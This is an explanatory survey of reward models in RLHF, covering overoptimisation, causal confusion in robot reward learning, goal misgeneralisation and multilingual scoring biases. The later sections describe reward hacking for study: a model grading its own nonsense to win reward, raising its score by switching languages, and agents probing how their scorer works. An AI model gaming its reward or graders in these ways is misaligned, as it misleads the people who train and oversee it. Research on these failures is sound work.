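A player who wins a level of an ARC-AGI-3 game sees the next level appear. A chatbot gets no such signal when it explains a diagnosis well, so its developers have to build one. They ask people to judge its answers and fit a *reward model* to those judgements. The reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score. The developers then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly.

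### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Raters usually see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The *Bradley-Terry* formula turns the reward model's scores into the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(x, B) − R(x, A)))

Here x is the prompt. If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the probability that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or about 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The formula is the Boltzmann-rational model from earlier sections, with two options and β = 1.

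Training a reward model on comparisons uses only the difference between its scores for two answers to the same prompt. If both answers in every pair are in the same language, a reward model that added 5 points to everything in Hindi would fit the comparisons equally well. Cao and colleagues found that different reward functions can similarly fit the same demonstrations.

Developers then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's scores, a process called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). They usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

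R(x, y) − c log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

π(y | x) is the probability that the model now gives answer y, π₀(y | x) is the probability before this training, and c sets the size of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the model's new answers is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the model has drifted. As Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) explain in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, the drift means that the reward model has to score answers unlike any in its training data.

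### True quality can fall while the score rises

Having people judge answers at every stage of this drift would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised against the smaller models using either reinforcement learning or *best-of-n*, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score.

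With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising. This is *reward model overoptimisation*. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score was approximately

d(a − bd) for best-of-n

d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning

The numbers a and b depend on the reward model and the method. For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which means picking the best of about 1,400 answers. At d = 5, the gain is back to zero. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

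Larger reward models were more robust to optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Penalising drift worked no better than stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Random errors in the reward model can't explain the fall in quality. Suppose half the variation in its scores is normally distributed noise unrelated to quality. On average, an answer that scores 2 points above average is then 1 point better, and one that scores 4 points above average is 2 points better. Choosing higher-scoring answers still improves quality, but by less than expected. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn that length is good, and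 the language model may then write answers far longer than anyone wants.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

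### Features that merely accompany good behaviour

A reward model can also fail after seeming to do very well in testing. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons of simulated robot movements, labelled using a known true reward. They then trained one set of robots on the learned reward and another on the true one.

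| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun very fast. High speeds were weakly correlated with high rewards in the training data, so the reward model gave a small bonus for speed, and the robot increased its reward by moving faster than in any training example. In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly every training example. The reward model learned to reward a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon behind the person's head.

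The accuracy test missed these errors because its comparisons came from the same kinds of movement as the training data. In another experiment, Tien and colleagues found that a reward model with 99.5% accuracy could lead to worse behaviour than one with 98.5%. Removing irrelevant features such as joint speeds helped a lot in the reaching task but not in the feeding task, where the misleading feature was the spoon's position, which the robot needs to know.

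### A correct reward and the wrong goal

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward function. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids obstacles and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

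An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the success rate alone is misleading. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. This small difference could just mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues made goal misgeneralisation much less common by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find it anywhere. These benefits of varied training agree with the theorems on choosing environments, since "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward until training includes a level where going right misses the coin.

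Researchers can tell a wrong reward from a wrongly learned goal by scoring the new behaviour with the reward function used in training. Under its learned reward, the spinning robot scored 45.0 and a robot trained on the true reward scored only 3.4, so the learned reward was wrong. The CoinRun agent gets no reward when it misses the coin, so the reward function was right and the policy was wrong. A chatbot could have both problems, since its reward model may contain errors and its policy may have learned a different goal that happened to score well in training.

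### Tests on unfamiliar prompts and languages

By 2026, researchers were testing reward models on less familiar material. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether 24 reward models could adapt to what a user asks for. Each test item has four answers in different styles and a prompt to suit each one. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another asks for an explanation for teenagers.

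The best reward model preferred the right answer in 69.97% of pairs, and the highest score for picking it from all four answers was 49.27%. A reward model that ignored the prompt and always ranked the four answers in the same order would score 50% and 25%. The best models therefore take some account of what the user wants, but they often choose the wrong answer. Some of these apparent mistakes may be errors in the benchmark, because language models wrote the prompts and answers, and people checked only a fifth of the items.

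A fixed set of test prompts can also miss important failures. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreements between reward models to choose test cases from a large pool of unlabelled prompts, then has a separate judge decide which model is right. The paper reports systematic failures to generalise.

Reward models still do worse outside English, according to *mR3* (2025). For *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), Zhou, Resck and colleagues gave four reward models and four language-model judges the same content in 23 languages, using professional translations. The content tended to get higher scores in languages with less text on the web.

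Developers often accept every answer that scores above a threshold. With one threshold for all languages, the share of answers that a reward model accepted differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. In one safety test, a reward model accepted 23% of English answers and 67% of Ukrainian ones. It ranked pairs correctly 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian, so the problem was hard to see from the usual accuracy test. Comparisons within one language can't reveal a bonus that every answer in that language receives, as in the Hindi example. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model in training could learn to raise its score by switching languages, though they did not test this.

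A separate threshold for each language would help only if the system identified the language correctly. When Zhou and colleagues wrapped Hindi content in English, a language detector labelled 44% of the prompts as English, and the share of accepted content rose from 50% to 75%.

### How much the remedies help

The simplest remedy is more data, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with newer models and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain in gold score were exactly proportional to √(log M), increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would make the gain 40% larger, and another hundredfold increase would add only 17%.

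The gain grows slowly because exceptional answers are rare. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 10 random answers is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. More comparisons let the learner choose reliably from a larger set, but each enlargement brings less. Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain cannot exceed

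σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the permitted KL divergence, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so a developer should let the model drift further only as the logarithm of the data grows. The experiments clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but log M fitted almost as well as √(log M). They also used no human labels, and they selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a language model.

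#### Fresh comparisons

Developers can also collect new comparisons as the language model changes. Wolf and colleagues simulated four rounds of this. In each round, they used a gold model to compare new answers to 1,000 instructions, fitted a new reward model, and trained the language model again. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences if training restarted from the original language model each time.

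This was true even when the reward model used only the latest 1,000 comparisons, so the benefit did not come only from having more data. Combining the comparisons from all the rounds worked better still. Most methods improved little after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. A language model that continued from the previous round instead of restarting often couldn't recover from earlier overoptimisation. The language model had only 410 million parameters and the reward models had at most 160 million, so the number of useful rounds may be different for larger systems.

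#### Ensembles and uncertainty

An *ensemble* combines the scores of several reward models, for instance by averaging them. Averaging reduces only the errors that the models do not share. If each model's error has a variance of 1 and any two errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging four models reduces the variance to 0.85, and adding more models cannot reduce it below 0.8.

Reviewing earlier work, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that ensembles help more when their members differ from the start of pre-training than when they differ only in fine-tuning. Even then, all the members share some failures. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments with smaller reward models, averaging the models from different rounds gave no significant gain over using the latest one. With larger reward models, ensembles came close to the results of combining all the comparisons.

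Disagreement between the reward models in an ensemble can also be a sign that a score is unreliable. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), this is the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, but a single model can also predict a range of scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) proposes using the width of this range when training the language model, so that training does not treat every score as equally reliable. The idea resembles inverse reward design, in which a robot is cautious about terrain its designer never considered.

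The estimate of uncertainty may fail on unfamiliar answers. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* describes an experiment by Gleave and Irving in which an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors. Using that uncertainty to choose which comparisons to collect worked no better than choosing at random. Models in an ensemble that all began as the same language model may agree on the same mistake.

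#### Repairing the reward

Another approach is to look for faults in the reward and correct them before training. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) compares models trained for medicine on automatically generated rewards with models trained on repaired ones, testing them on unseen medical tasks and on tasks outside medicine.

| Test | Original model | Generated reward | Repaired reward |
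|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law (PRBench Hard) | 0.189 | about 0.20 | 0.255 |
| Science and consulting (ProfBench) | 0.345 | about 0.39 | 0.425 |
| Unseen medical tasks (HealthBench Hard) | 0.143 | 0.188 | 0.246 |

The repairs therefore helped beyond the tasks for which the researchers had made them. On physics questions, however, they made almost no difference.

### Models that work out how they are scored

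A system can exploit a reward model without understanding it, because training reinforces whatever scores well. A more capable system might infer the scoring rule and plan how to exploit it. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their formulas might not hold for stronger ones.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) examines an extreme case, in which a model grades its own answers and receives the grade as its reward. A model that honestly grades a fairly good answer 0.7 receives a reward of 0.7, but it could receive 1 by writing nonsense and grading it 1. The paper predicts inflated grades and finds them in its experiments. Inflated grades alone don't show that the model inferred how its reward is set, because ordinary reinforcement learning would favour high grades even if it hadn't.

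Researchers therefore also read what models write while reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) collected 3,000 outputs from each of six open models and had a judge look for signs that the model thought it was being evaluated. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no such sign, and no more than 0.2% described changing strategy because of it. The models may have recognised tests more often than their outputs showed, and the results may not apply to larger models or other tests.

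A model may mention a grader without the grader having influenced its answer. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses requests in which the user claims to be one of the model's graders. A second language model reads the reasoning and records separately whether it mentions the grader, gives the grader as a reason to answer, or expresses suspicion of a test. Researchers would still need to run the same requests without the claim to see whether it changed what the model did.

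METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents in one incident seemed to be driven mainly by a desire to understand how the scorer worked. A single incident doesn't establish how common such behaviour is, but it is a reason not to dismiss the possibility just because tests of open models found low rates.

### Tracing a failure to its cause

In most of the simulations in earlier sections, the experimenter decided in advance which reward functions the learner could consider, and nobody would have thought to include "fold the arm and spin". By studying trained systems, researchers can find failures like this one and see which goal a neural network learns when many goals fit the training data.

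It is hard to find out why a trained AI system fails in a new setting, because its behaviour is ambiguous evidence about its goals, just as a person's is. The CoinRun agents might have learned to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. Agents reached it 114 times and kept going right every time. But the part of the network that estimates value gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so the policy and the value function had learned different wrong goals from the same correct reward.

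The cause is harder to identify when a chatbot's answers become too long. The raters may have preferred long answers that they would not want in practice. The reward model may have given too much weight to a modest preference for length. Or the reward model may score the long answers poorly, and the chatbot may have kept a habit that was rewarded in training. Researchers could check the raters' preferences by asking people to use the answers, and check the reward model by comparing its scores for long and short versions. To confirm the cause, they would ideally retrain the chatbot with only one thing changed, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin, but retraining a large model is expensive.

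Researchers also need a measure of true quality. A gold reward model is an inexpensive one, but its scores count as correct by definition, so it leaves out the mistakes human raters make about what people want. If researchers use a language model as the judge instead, its biases, such as scoring some languages higher, could hide the failure or make one seem to occur.
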